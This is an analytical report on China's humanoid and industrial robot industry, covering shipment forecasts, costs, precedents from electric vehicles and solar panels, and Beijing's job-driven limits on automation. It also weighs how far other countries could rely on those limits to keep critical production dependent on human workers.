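The research firm SAG's count looks very different from Counterpoint's, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70 percent of 19,100 shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two counts may differ less than they seem to if "commercial" includes dancing in shopping centres and greeting visitors. Figures from two other research firms are closer to Counterpoint's. IDC (2026) reported in April that over 85 percent of deployments were in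 shows, education, data collection and guided tours. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10 percent of the humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly in small trials.

### From 100,000 robots to 4,000

Gan Xiaobin, an MIIT official, said in July that China could build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, about five times as many as in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的2026，产量狂欢与落地迷思*. Shipment forecasts are much lower. Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 worldwide and SAG nearly 60,000, while the Chinese research firm GGII expects 62,500 in China alone, according to 钛媒体's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？*.

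| | Humanoids | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2026 (forecast) | over 100,000 | MIIT |
| Shipments in 2026 (forecasts) | 50,000 to 62,500 | Counterpoint, SAG, GGII |
| Shipments, first half of 2026 | about 22,000 | Counterpoint |
| Shipped to factories and warehouses, first half of 2026 | about 4,000 | Calculated from Counterpoint |

Part of the gap is robots that never leave their makers. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) notes that Morgan Stanley's forecast leaves out robots built as prototypes, for trials before an order or for a company's own use. Others are waiting for buyers. UBTech ranked third in output in the first half but fourth in shipments, which 钛媒体 takes as a sign of unsold stock or late deliveries. Its inventories grew by 71 percent in those six months, according to 郑久宇.

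Analysts also differ on what counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint includes robots on wheels and half-size models, and other counts may be even broader. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry committee's figure for China that is almost double Counterpoint's figure for the whole world.

MIIT's forecast may turn out too high. But if makers build 100,000 humanoids and ship 60,000, the other 40,000, about twice as many as the world built in 2025, will be in the makers' own laboratories, showrooms and storerooms.

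### Why factories hold back

Most humanoids are slower than people. Daily Observer's *Humanoid robots aren’t ready to take jobs yet* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a worker at a Liuzhou training centre as saying its robots do simple tasks at 20 percent of a person's speed or output. UBTech says its industrial humanoids went from 30 percent of a worker's output at the start of 2025 to 60 percent by August 2026, and 80 percent at some workstations. UBTech measured this itself, on carrying and sorting jobs that engineers had carefully prepared.

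Robots can beat people at narrow jobs. *从“上场”到“进厂”* (方, 张 and 顾, 2026) describes one at a station for cutting screw threads into seat-belt parts. It has shortened the cycle from about 18 seconds to 12.9 at best.

Longer tasks are harder for robots. At a robot contest in Beijing in August, the winner of the catering event took 6 minutes 55 seconds to pick up some food, heat it in a microwave and fetch a drink. *人形机器人，进入淘汰赛* (许, 2026) suggests a shop assistant might need one or two minutes.

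Errors are as big a problem as speed. A humanoid that just met the battery-factory targets in MIIT's planning form for humanoid trials would attempt 240 connections an hour and fail at two or three of them, so someone would have to stay nearby to help. Errors also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a robot that cannot correct its own mistakes will complete a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time.

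Success rates fall further when the task or the surroundings change. 许 reports that a robot that nearly always succeeds with jeans may fail with a dress, and that a robot may handle a stiff charging cable but not a soft one. A Fudan University team tested AI models on a simulated robot arm. The best succeeded over 94 percent of the time, but most models fell below 30 percent after the team changed conditions such as the lighting, the camera angle and the position of objects. A factory that makes one product for years can tolerate this, but it can usually use an ordinary robot arm instead.

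The hardware also has limits. 钛媒体 puts the battery life of current humanoids at one to three hours, partly because a 70-kilogram robot on legs uses 200 to 300 watts just to stay upright. UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery, but TechSpot reports that a person has to change its hands between tasks and that its joints need to last longer for continuous factory work.

All this reduces the hours a robot works. Over 11 months, two humanoids from the American company Figure worked about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant. Together they averaged about 114 hours a month, compared with 174 for one full-time worker.

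Humanoids are also expensive to run. 观潮新消费 estimates that operating and maintaining one costs 500,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, on top of its purchase price. In the first months of a project, a factory may need almost one technician per robot. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* projects a far lower operating cost of about $2 (14 yuan) an hour for advanced humanoids that cost $20,000 to $30,000.

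The table compares both estimates with a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. It assumes that a robot does 60 percent as much work per hour as a person and, for the higher estimate, runs 6,000 hours a year.

| | Cost per hour (yuan) | Cost of one worker-hour of output (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 38 | 38 |
| Humanoid, Roland Berger's projection | 14 | 23 |
| Humanoid, 500,000 yuan a year to run | 83 | 139 |

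If Roland Berger is right, a factory could save money with a robot much slower than its workers. At today's running costs, however, it would lose money even if the robot were free. An analyst interviewed in 财联社's *出货已超4万台，工厂准备好为“人形”买单了吗？* (2026) says that only very heavy, continuous work narrows the cost gap, and only slightly.

Factories can also get many of the benefits of AI without buying humanoid robots. IDC valued China's 2025 market for industrial embodied-AI robots at 5.74 billion yuan, of which 3.62 billion was for systems built on ordinary industrial robots. In *从炫技到干活 从分歧到共识*, 杨, 郑 and 王 (2026) describe watching two robot arms sort parcels of random shapes and materials at up to 1,816 an hour. The carmaker Geely, which has tested UBTech's humanoids, told Reuters that robot arms and automated vehicles still do all the key tasks on its assembly line.

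### What a bust would remove

At the pace of early 2026, about 8,000 humanoids a year would go to factories and warehouses. If a funding collapse halved that number, the loss of 4,000 robots would equal 1.1 percent of the 354,000 industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025. This estimate overstates the loss, because some of the 8,000 go to other countries and many are only on trial.

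The failure of small makers would matter even less. The companies outside the top five together shipped about 3,000 humanoids for all uses in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, China's output of industrial robots rose by 28 percent, according to 北京青年报's *我国人形机器人整机产品超全球半数* (2026).

A bust would have a larger effect if humanoids improve. Morgan Stanley expects annual humanoid shipments of 446,000 by 2030. If half of those went to factories and warehouses, and a bust halved that number, the loss would be about 110,000 robots a year, more than a fifth of the industrial robots China would install in 2029 on the IFR's forecast. A bust now could therefore slow robotization mainly by delaying humanoids that do not yet work well enough to sell.

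### Electric vehicles

China had about 500 electric-vehicle makers in 2019 and about 100 in 2023, according to Bloomberg. In September 2021 the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, said there were too many and called for mergers. WM Motor, once a leading start-up, filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and the company behind the Neta brand followed in 2025.

None of this reduced output. The table's car figures come from the national carmakers' association and include plug-in hybrids. Its solar figures come from the solar industry association and are in gigawatts, which measure how much power the panels can produce.

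| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles made (million) | 3.5 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Electric vehicles exported (million) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Solar panels made (gigawatts) | 182 | about 500 | 588 |
| Solar panels exported (gigawatts) | about 100 | about 210 | about 240 |

Electric-vehicle output reached 16.6 million in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026 it was 9 million, nearly 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to 中国电子报 (2026). Exports more than doubled to 2.9 million while sales inside China fell, so foreign buyers accounted for all the growth.

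The price war that ruined weaker carmakers also made cars cheaper for buyers. BYD launched its small electric Seagull in 2023 at 73,800 yuan and was offering it for 55,800 in May 2025.

Withdrawing support from buyers had more effect than issuing warnings to manufacturers. In 2019, after Beijing cut subsidies for buying electric vehicles, output of the vehicles fell by about 2 percent, but it grew again the next year.

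### Solar panels

The solar industry has been through several shake-outs. In 2013 the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, then one of the world's largest panel makers, went bankrupt, yet China's panel output rose from about 23 gigawatts in 2012 to 27 in 2013. Beijing supported demand by guaranteeing solar farms a price for their electricity, and the amount of solar power installed each year in China more than doubled.

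In 2018 the government instead abruptly restricted subsidies for new solar farms. Installations in China fell from 53 gigawatts in 2017 to 30 in 2019. Makers still produced more panels each year because they could sell them abroad. This is probably the closest precedent for a real slowdown in robotization, because the industry kept growing while fewer of its products were installed in China.

The latest solar glut began in 2023. Panel prices fell from about 1.8 yuan per watt at the start of that year to about 0.7 at the end of 2024. Reuters reported that more than 40 solar companies had gone bankrupt, left the stock market or been bought since 2024, and that five of the largest had cut about 87,000 jobs in a year. Output still rose, and so did installations in China.

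### The campaign against involution

*Neijuan*, or involution, is the Chinese term for ruinous competition among near-identical firms. The Party leadership began warning against it in July 2024. A year later, a commission led by Xi called for outdated factories to close and for action against disorderly price-cutting.

Solar companies had already begun to cut production, but only at the start of the supply chain. Output of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, fell 44 percent year on year in the first half of 2025, while output of finished panels rose 14 percent. As the campaign began, the price of polysilicon rose from about 35 yuan a kilogram to over 50 by September. In December several producers set up a joint company to buy up and close surplus capacity. The following month the market regulator warned the industry not to fix prices or divide up production, which limited how far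 companies could coordinate cuts.

Beijing then abolished the tax rebate on solar exports from April 2026. That could affect output more than a speech would, because makers earn less on every panel they sell abroad.

In the car industry, regulators summoned manufacturers in mid-2025 and in December published draft rules against selling below cost. Some carmakers turned to other kinds of discount. In January 2026 Tesla offered Chinese buyers seven-year loans at very low interest, and rivals including Xiaomi followed. Such loans can lower the buyer's monthly payments without changing the sticker price.

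The campaign is meant to let companies earn a profit, not to reduce the number of cars or panels in use. But if officials ever stopped robot makers from cutting prices, they would slow adoption more directly than a wave of bankruptcies would, since factories would pay more for each robot.

Local governments have made both industries harder to shrink, partly because a city receives a share of the value-added tax on goods made there, even if the buyers live elsewhere. In 2012 the city of Xinyu put 500 million yuan of the solar company LDK's debt into its own budget, but LDK still collapsed. In 2020 state investors led by the city of Hefei agreed to put 7 billion yuan into the struggling carmaker NIO, which later sold over 200,000 cars a year. A success like this makes it easier for other mayors to justify rescuing a company that will fail.

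### Will robots follow cars and solar panels?

Those who think robot use can grow even as robot makers fail can point to falling prices. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. Bankruptcies among robot makers would not destroy the suppliers of motors, gears and sensors, many of which also serve other industries. MERICS considers China's lead in electric vehicles an advantage in humanoids. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that waste is "part of the discovery mechanism" in China's approach, which fills an industry with companies and relies on competition to sort out the good ones.

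Developing robots may even require some overproduction. The tech investor Robert Wu argues that AI models for robots require data, and that collecting it takes many robots. Surplus robots built today may therefore help train the ones that factories buy in a few years.

But the fall in prices is partly misleading. 郑久宇 notes that most models under 100,000 yuan cannot withstand harsh factory conditions, can lift only about 2 kilograms per arm, and run for only one or two hours. Prices of full-size industrial humanoids have fallen much more slowly. UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids averaged about 760,000 yuan per robot sold in 2025 and 640,000 in the first half of 2026, a drop of 16 percent.

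Reuters contrasts humanoid robots with cars and solar panels, which were mature products when China expanded production. A cheap electric car does the same job as an expensive one, but a factory can't use a humanoid that drops parts, even if it is cheap.

Much of the current demand comes from the state. Reuters examined nearly 1,000 tenders and found that public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. Some of that money pays for training centres. 中国信通院's *具身智能训练场研究报告（2026年）* (2026) finds that many of these centres duplicate one another, produce limited data and have no lasting business model. Local officials had hoped that one centre in Beijing would create a data market worth 5 billion yuan within three years. It closed in August after less than 18 months.

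Exports are also less likely to absorb a surplus of humanoids than a surplus of solar panels. Foreign buyers kept Chinese solar makers busy when Beijing cut subsidies at home, but the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026. Other countries can still buy them, though their factories face the same problems with the robots' speed, errors and cost.

If public money and private investment both dried up, the length of the delay would depend on how much progress was still needed. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, thinks robots will be able to do most tasks in unfamiliar places in two to three years at best, or five to ten on a cautious estimate. Companies with cash could survive a two-year wait, but if it took ten years, many would have to give up on general-purpose humanoids and sell simpler machines.

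The precedents of cars and solar panels seem to apply to industrial robots, because factories already know what a robot arm can do and what it saves. They are much weaker guides to humanoids, at least until factories buy humanoids in large numbers without public help. A humanoid bust would therefore probably delay the replacement of the last workers in a highly automated plant but save few jobs elsewhere. That delay could be short if the AI developed for humanoids works as well on arms and wheeled machines.

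### What to watch

Repeat orders are the best early sign. A first order may be only a test, and a buyer that is also a shareholder may have other reasons to order. An investor quoted by 郑久宇 judges robot companies only by how much of their revenue comes from unrelated customers and whether those customers buy again in the second year. He thinks fewer than ten companies do well on both. UBTech says its main industrial customers have reordered, but only in batches of a few dozen.

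The next test is whether shipments of humanoids to factories and warehouses keep rising if funding stays low through 2027. If they rise while start-ups close, robots are following the path of electric cars. If they fall when public bodies buy less, demand was too weak without public purchases. Total shipments are a poor guide, since a fashion for cheap, toy-like humanoids could double them without increasing the number of robots at work.

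Payments also matter, because factories that save money with their robots should be able to pay for them on time. At the end of June, customers owed UBTech 2.2 billion yuan, far more than its revenue for the previous six months, and over a third of that debt was more than a year old.

Figures on working hours would be more useful still, but few companies publish them. A humanoid that works 170 hours a month at full speed replaces one worker, while one that works 57 hours, as the BMW robots did on average, replaces at most a third of a worker. Industrial-robot installations should be tracked separately, because a fall during a humanoid bust would more likely be due to weak car sales or a lack of credit than to the failure of humanoid makers.

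## How far the rest of the world could rely on these limits

Other governments could expect China's internal limits to hold back driverless taxis and delivery vans in some cities for months at a time. They could not count on the limits to keep chip plants, data centres or weapons factories dependent on people, which matters more to anyone worried about AI escaping human control. Even if the limits slowed robotization in all factories for five years, they might delay the growth of the robot stock by only about a year. How far outsiders can rely on the limits depends on which workplaces they cover, how long they last, how quickly Beijing can drop them, whether they would hold in a crisis and whether anyone abroad would notice a change.

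### A limit that needs no treaty

A treaty to slow robotization would be hard to enforce, because each side would suspect the other of automating in secret. But if China slowed down to avoid unrest at home, it would have little reason to evade its own limits. Other countries would then benefit without offering anything in return or having to trust Chinese promises.

Some evidence suggests that Beijing itself is increasingly worried about jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks over the next decade. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024, and a similar group ranked jobs second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, but senior officials seem to have become more worried too. Semafor cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a vice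 premier was "shaken" in 2025 when China's largest employers warned him about what AI could do to their workforces.

According to Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, the General Office's call for caution in October 2026 was the first time an authoritative central body had so clearly told officials to slow AI adoption. Farquharson adds that the government still strongly favours spreading AI and mainly wants more time to retrain people.

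If Beijing already wants some jobs to change slowly, it would give up less by agreeing with other countries on a shared slower pace. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, says in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that Chinese policymakers might copy Western governments in supervising big technology companies more strictly. One could infer from her remark that they might also accept a shared rule on robots, such as a minimum notice period before a company replaces many workers. But foreign negotiators would risk giving something up in return for a concession that Beijing would have made anyway.

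Even Scanlon, who makes the best-known case for these limits, does not suggest relying on them, and concludes that it "remains to be seen" whether the tension between jobs and AI will slow AI's spread.

### Which workplaces the limits reach

In its October opinions, the General Office asks for caution in labour-intensive industries but does not mention chip plants, data centres or military production, where fewer jobs are at stake. It wants people and machines to work together as industry modernizes, but sets no minimum number of workers. The severance rules do not affect a new lights-out plant either, because it has no existing staff to dismiss.

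Some Chinese experts worry most about areas that these limits barely affect. According to MERICS, they expect the risks from AI to grow massively as it begins to control machines and connects to military systems and power grids. MERICS also finds that safety research lags far behind the development of new capabilities.

The limits could still matter indirectly, because a chip plant without workers needs chemicals and spare parts from outside. If people drive the lorries that deliver them, those drivers could refuse to supply the plant. A rule protecting lorry drivers' jobs could therefore keep the plant dependent on people, even if nobody considered chips when writing it.

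A rule can protect most jobs and still let machines take over the ones that critical production depends on. Suppose a city caps driverless lorries at 10 percent of its fleet. Nine in ten drivers would keep their jobs, but the driverless lorries might be enough to supply every chip plant and power station in the city. To keep critical production dependent on people, a limit would have to cover particular routes and workplaces, and protecting employment doesn't require that.

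### How long they would last

Sheehan guesses that the authorities see obstacles to layoffs as a way to "buy some time", not as a permanent solution. Farquharson interprets the October opinions in much the same way. If both are right, officials expect to loosen the limits once enough people have retrained or retired.

An ageing workforce should weaken the limits even if officials never loosen them, because owners can cut jobs as people retire. Better welfare could weaken them too, because people with a secure income have less reason to protest when they lose their jobs. But better welfare seems a long way off, so Beijing may have to worry about layoffs for a long time. According to Sheehan, Xi warned in a 2021 speech against welfare that makes people idle, and criticized Latin American governments for being too generous. One of the scholars Farquharson covers thinks that social security reforms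 could take ten to twenty years.

However, a lack of welfare can also speed up automation. Many of the economists Farquharson covers fear that job losses will reduce household spending, which would lower companies' profits and push them to replace even more workers. Fear of unrest could then make officials more cautious about automation, while weak demand makes factory owners less cautious.

The limits could also become stricter before they fade. Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators often begin with a vague rule and make it more precise over several years. They first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021 but hardly enforced the rule, and did not settle the details until autumn 2025. Assessments of how AI affects jobs may be developing in the same way. They appeared in AI Plus in August 2025, and a national standard with voluntary guidance for generative AI followed a couple of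 months later. In October 2026 the General Office made them compulsory for some projects. If the process takes as long as it did for labels, detailed requirements would arrive around 2029.

### What a temporary limit buys

A calculation shows how much a temporary slowdown might delay robotization. Suppose China has 2 million industrial robots, about its total at the end of 2024, and the number grows by 12 percent a year. It would reach 10 million in 14.2 years (log 5 / log 1.12). At 9 percent a year, it would take 18.7 years.

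If growth is 9 percent for five years and then returns to 12 percent, China has 3.08 million robots after five years instead of 3.52 million. It then needs another 10.4 years to reach 10 million, or 15.4 years in total, which is about 1.2 years longer than without the five-year limit.

| Annual growth in the number of robots | Years to reach 10 million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12% throughout | 14.2 | None |
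| 9% throughout | 18.7 | 4.5 years |
| 9% for five years, then 12% | 15.4 | 1.2 years |
| 9% for five years, 15% for five years, then 12% | 14.2 | Less than two weeks |

The last row shows what happens if factories catch up. An owner who puts off buying a robot may still want one later, when it is probably cheaper and better. Five years of 15 percent growth would eliminate almost all of the delay.

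All these rates are assumptions. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9 percent in 2025, according to the IFR. China's grew faster, by at most about 17 percent, depending on how many old robots its factories scrapped. Growth of 12 percent a year until 2039 would also be remarkable, because by then factories would be adding about a million robots a year, not counting replacements.

Each year of growth at 9 percent instead of 12 delays any later milestone by a little under three months, whatever the starting number or the target. A complete halt would delay it by a full year for every year it lasted, but nothing Beijing has done to factory robots comes close to that.

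The calculation also counts every robot equally. China could have 10 million welding and packing robots and still need people to repair its power stations, while a much smaller number of skilled, mobile robots could end that dependence. The 1.2 years is therefore how much later China would reach a given number of robots, which is different from how much later its production could do without people.

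### How fast Beijing can drop a limit

The best-documented example of a reversal is the campaign against China's internet companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from going public two days before what would have been the world's largest listing. On Christmas Eve the market regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Ant's affiliate Alibaba, and Alibaba's market value fell by more than $100 billion on the next trading day. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion. Regulators also stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from adding customers for 18 months and fined it 8 billion yuan.

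Angela Zhang, interviewed by Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, says the crackdown lasted about 18 months before the government sent clear signals in early 2022 that it was easing. Other steps followed over more than a year:

- On 29 April 2022 the Party's Politburo called for an end to the special campaign and a return to normal supervision, according to China Briefing's *China Eases its Crackdown on the Technology Sector*.
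- In May Liu He, a vice premier, hinted that the crackdown was ending. Investors were unconvinced, as Gordon (2022) reported in *China’s economy czar hinted that Beijing’s crackdown on tech stocks is coming to an end*.
- In January 2023 Didi began accepting new customers again. The head of the banking regulator said the campaign to correct 14 platforms' financial businesses was "basically completed", according to The Wire China (2023).
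- In July 2023 Ant and the internet company Tencent received fines that observers took to be the last, according to China Briefing's *China Signals Support for Platform Companies Amid Easing ‘Tech Crackdown’*.

Zhang explains such swings in *Agility Over Stability* (2021). Chinese regulators depend on the top leadership and face few checks from courts. While leaders favour an industry, regulators avoid confronting it and pass little bad news upwards. Once leaders demand action, regulators compete to show toughness. She compares this to "bang-bang control" in engineering, where a controller switches abruptly between two states, such as off and full power. The leadership also learns late about a crackdown's harm, so it may change course suddenly. In the interview with Hendrix, she gives the end of China's Covid restrictions as another example.

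Concern about jobs helped persuade the government to loosen a limit on technology companies. A 2022 comment published by ChinaFile noted that growth and stability had become priorities before that autumn's Party congress. Asia Times adds that by June 2023 the recovery was faltering and youth unemployment had passed 21 percent, although the authorities had probably also achieved most of their aims. By inference, the same concern could loosen limits on robots if robot makers and their suppliers came to employ enough people.

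Some effects of the crackdown outlasted its reversal. China Briefing's *Is China's 'Tech Crackdown' Over?* warned that regulation would not return to what it had been. Alibaba founder Jack Ma's share of the votes at Ant fell from over 50 percent to 6 percent. Zhang told Hendrix that the crackdown also damaged investors' confidence and entrepreneurs' morale.

A limit on robots would probably have lasting effects on robot makers, but not on the factories that use their machines. A start-up that loses its investors and engineers may never recover, but a factory owner can order robot arms as soon as officials stop discouraging it. Officials could also drop an informal instruction, such as the securities regulator's window guidance on listings, without publishing anything or holding a vote.

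### A crisis or a foreign lead

China's response to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave an early indication of what happens to its limits when a foreign rival takes the lead. Until then, the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, had issued China's most influential AI rules. According to Sheehan, the leadership's priorities shifted after the release from control to catching up. The leadership put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy, and the Cyberspace Administration greatly weakened its rules on generative AI.

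China's leaders have also seen that a crackdown can weaken the country's companies against foreign rivals. Zhang told Hendrix that the gap between Chinese and American technology giants seemed to have widened, because American companies grew quickly during the AI boom while Chinese ones were still recovering. Leaders who blame the crackdown for this would be reluctant to hold back robots while an American company was ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that gaining an edge over the United States is already an aim of AI Plus.

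Sheehan gives one reason to think that limits could survive commercial competition. When China was one of many countries offering cheap labour, a Chinese company that kept unnecessary workers could lose orders to a foreign rival. China now dominates many supply chains, so some of its companies may be able to afford more workers than they need. This argument applies best to industries with few strong foreign competitors, and less well where Chinese companies compete with one another on price.

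In a war or a blockade, the army would need recruits and factories would need to produce more. Replacing workers with machines would help with both, and unemployment would be a much smaller worry. There is no recent precedent for how Beijing would treat limits on robots in those conditions, but it would be unwise to expect them to last in any industry that supplied the army. A cap on robotaxis might survive because it would barely hinder the army, but it would not make weapons factories any more dependent on people.

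### What outsiders could see

Officials never publish some of the most important instructions. Outsiders know about the tighter rules on robot listings and the possible limit on Meituan's delivery vehicles only because unnamed people described them. If officials withdrew such instructions, outsiders might not find out.

Even the origin of the limits is partly unclear. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that events in Wuhan changed how officials thought about jobs. He first heard about the protest there as a kind of strike, in which taxi drivers repeatedly booked robotaxis and cancelled at the last minute until the service was paralysed. He searched online and found no trace of such a strike. It may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence.

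Robot statistics would be slow to show a change. The IFR published its 2025 figures in late September 2026. If Beijing dropped a limit on factory robots in January 2027, the first full-year figures would therefore appear in about September 2028, 20 months later.

Even with those figures, ordinary changes in demand for cars or phones could hide the start or end of a limit for several years. In the example above, growth of 9 percent instead of 12 means 60,000 fewer robots after the first year. China's annual installations rose by about 59,000 between 2024 and 2025 without any known change in limits on factory robots.

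More closely watched industries have similar data gaps. Many governments follow China's chip industry closely, but *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data on how fast Chinese buyers are replacing foreign chips. It relies instead on separate indicators such as market shares and reported orders.

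Robotaxis are easier to monitor because they operate on public streets, and companies listed on foreign exchanges publish their fleet sizes. A foreign government could probably detect a new freeze on permits within a few months, but it would have much more trouble finding out that a chip plant had replaced its last maintenance crew with robots.

### How foreign pressure changes the limits

American tariffs may give Chinese factories another reason to automate. OODA Loop reports that robots help them keep export prices low, which gives China an advantage in the trade war. Suppose a factory sells a fan to an American importer for 100 yuan, and the United States introduces a 10 percent tariff. If robots allow the factory to cut its price to 90 yuan, the importer pays 99 yuan including the tariff, slightly less than before. A much higher tariff could discourage automation by closing the American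 market, since a factory with too few orders has little use for more robots.

Restrictions on Chinese robots themselves seem unlikely to slow robotization in China. Chan (2026), in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, cites Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, who says the American ban of July 2026 removes an important future market but will not materially slow China's development of humanoids, because China has a large manufacturing base and can sell them elsewhere. Makers that lose American customers might even offer lower prices to Chinese factories.

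In October Donald Trump declared that robot imports threatened American national security, which could lead to tariffs after 180 days. The White House says the United States imports most of its factory robots (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). Tariffs could therefore slow robotization more in American factories than in Chinese ones, at least until American companies made more robots.

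Export controls could do more, because Chinese humanoid makers still depend on foreign parts. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Cheung (2025) called for targeted controls on AI chips, navigation sensors and the actuators that make a robot move. MERICS reports that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90 percent of a specialized ball screw used for precise movement. If all three stopped selling to China, its humanoid makers would probably struggle for some time. But a parts shortage is an external limit, and it would give Beijing a stronger security reason to support its robot makers.

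CSIS finds that export controls on chips have slowed China's progress with the most advanced chips but sped up its drive to make its own. Chinese companies supplied about 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. A commentary in Fortune (2025) similarly predicted that American tariffs would speed up China's move to technological self-sufficiency.

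It is harder to say how much of this growth the controls caused. Beijing had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2014, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. CSIS points out that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022, but the main American controls began only that October and cannot explain most of the fall. The clearest change CSIS describes is that Chinese companies became more willing to buy domestic chips. They had long avoided them because foreign chips were better, but now they risked losing foreign supplies. Controls on robot parts could have the same effect on factories that now prefer Japanese components.

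If foreign governments instead slowed their own use of robots, Beijing might feel less need to hurry. Tang Yao made a similar argument about robotaxis. Zhang thinks Beijing might copy stricter Western supervision, which also suggests that restraint in one country can lead to restraint in another.

But Beijing might also see restraint abroad as an opportunity to get further ahead. In her interview with The Strategist, Zhang discusses Beijing's lenient approach to AI, which she has described as a way to give Chinese companies a "competitive advantage" over American and European ones. No country has yet slowed its own robotization to see how Beijing would respond. A foreign government could first propose a smaller step, such as exchanging figures on how many people still work in chip plants and power stations. If Beijing agreed, outsiders would have a way to tell whether those workplaces still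 depended on people.
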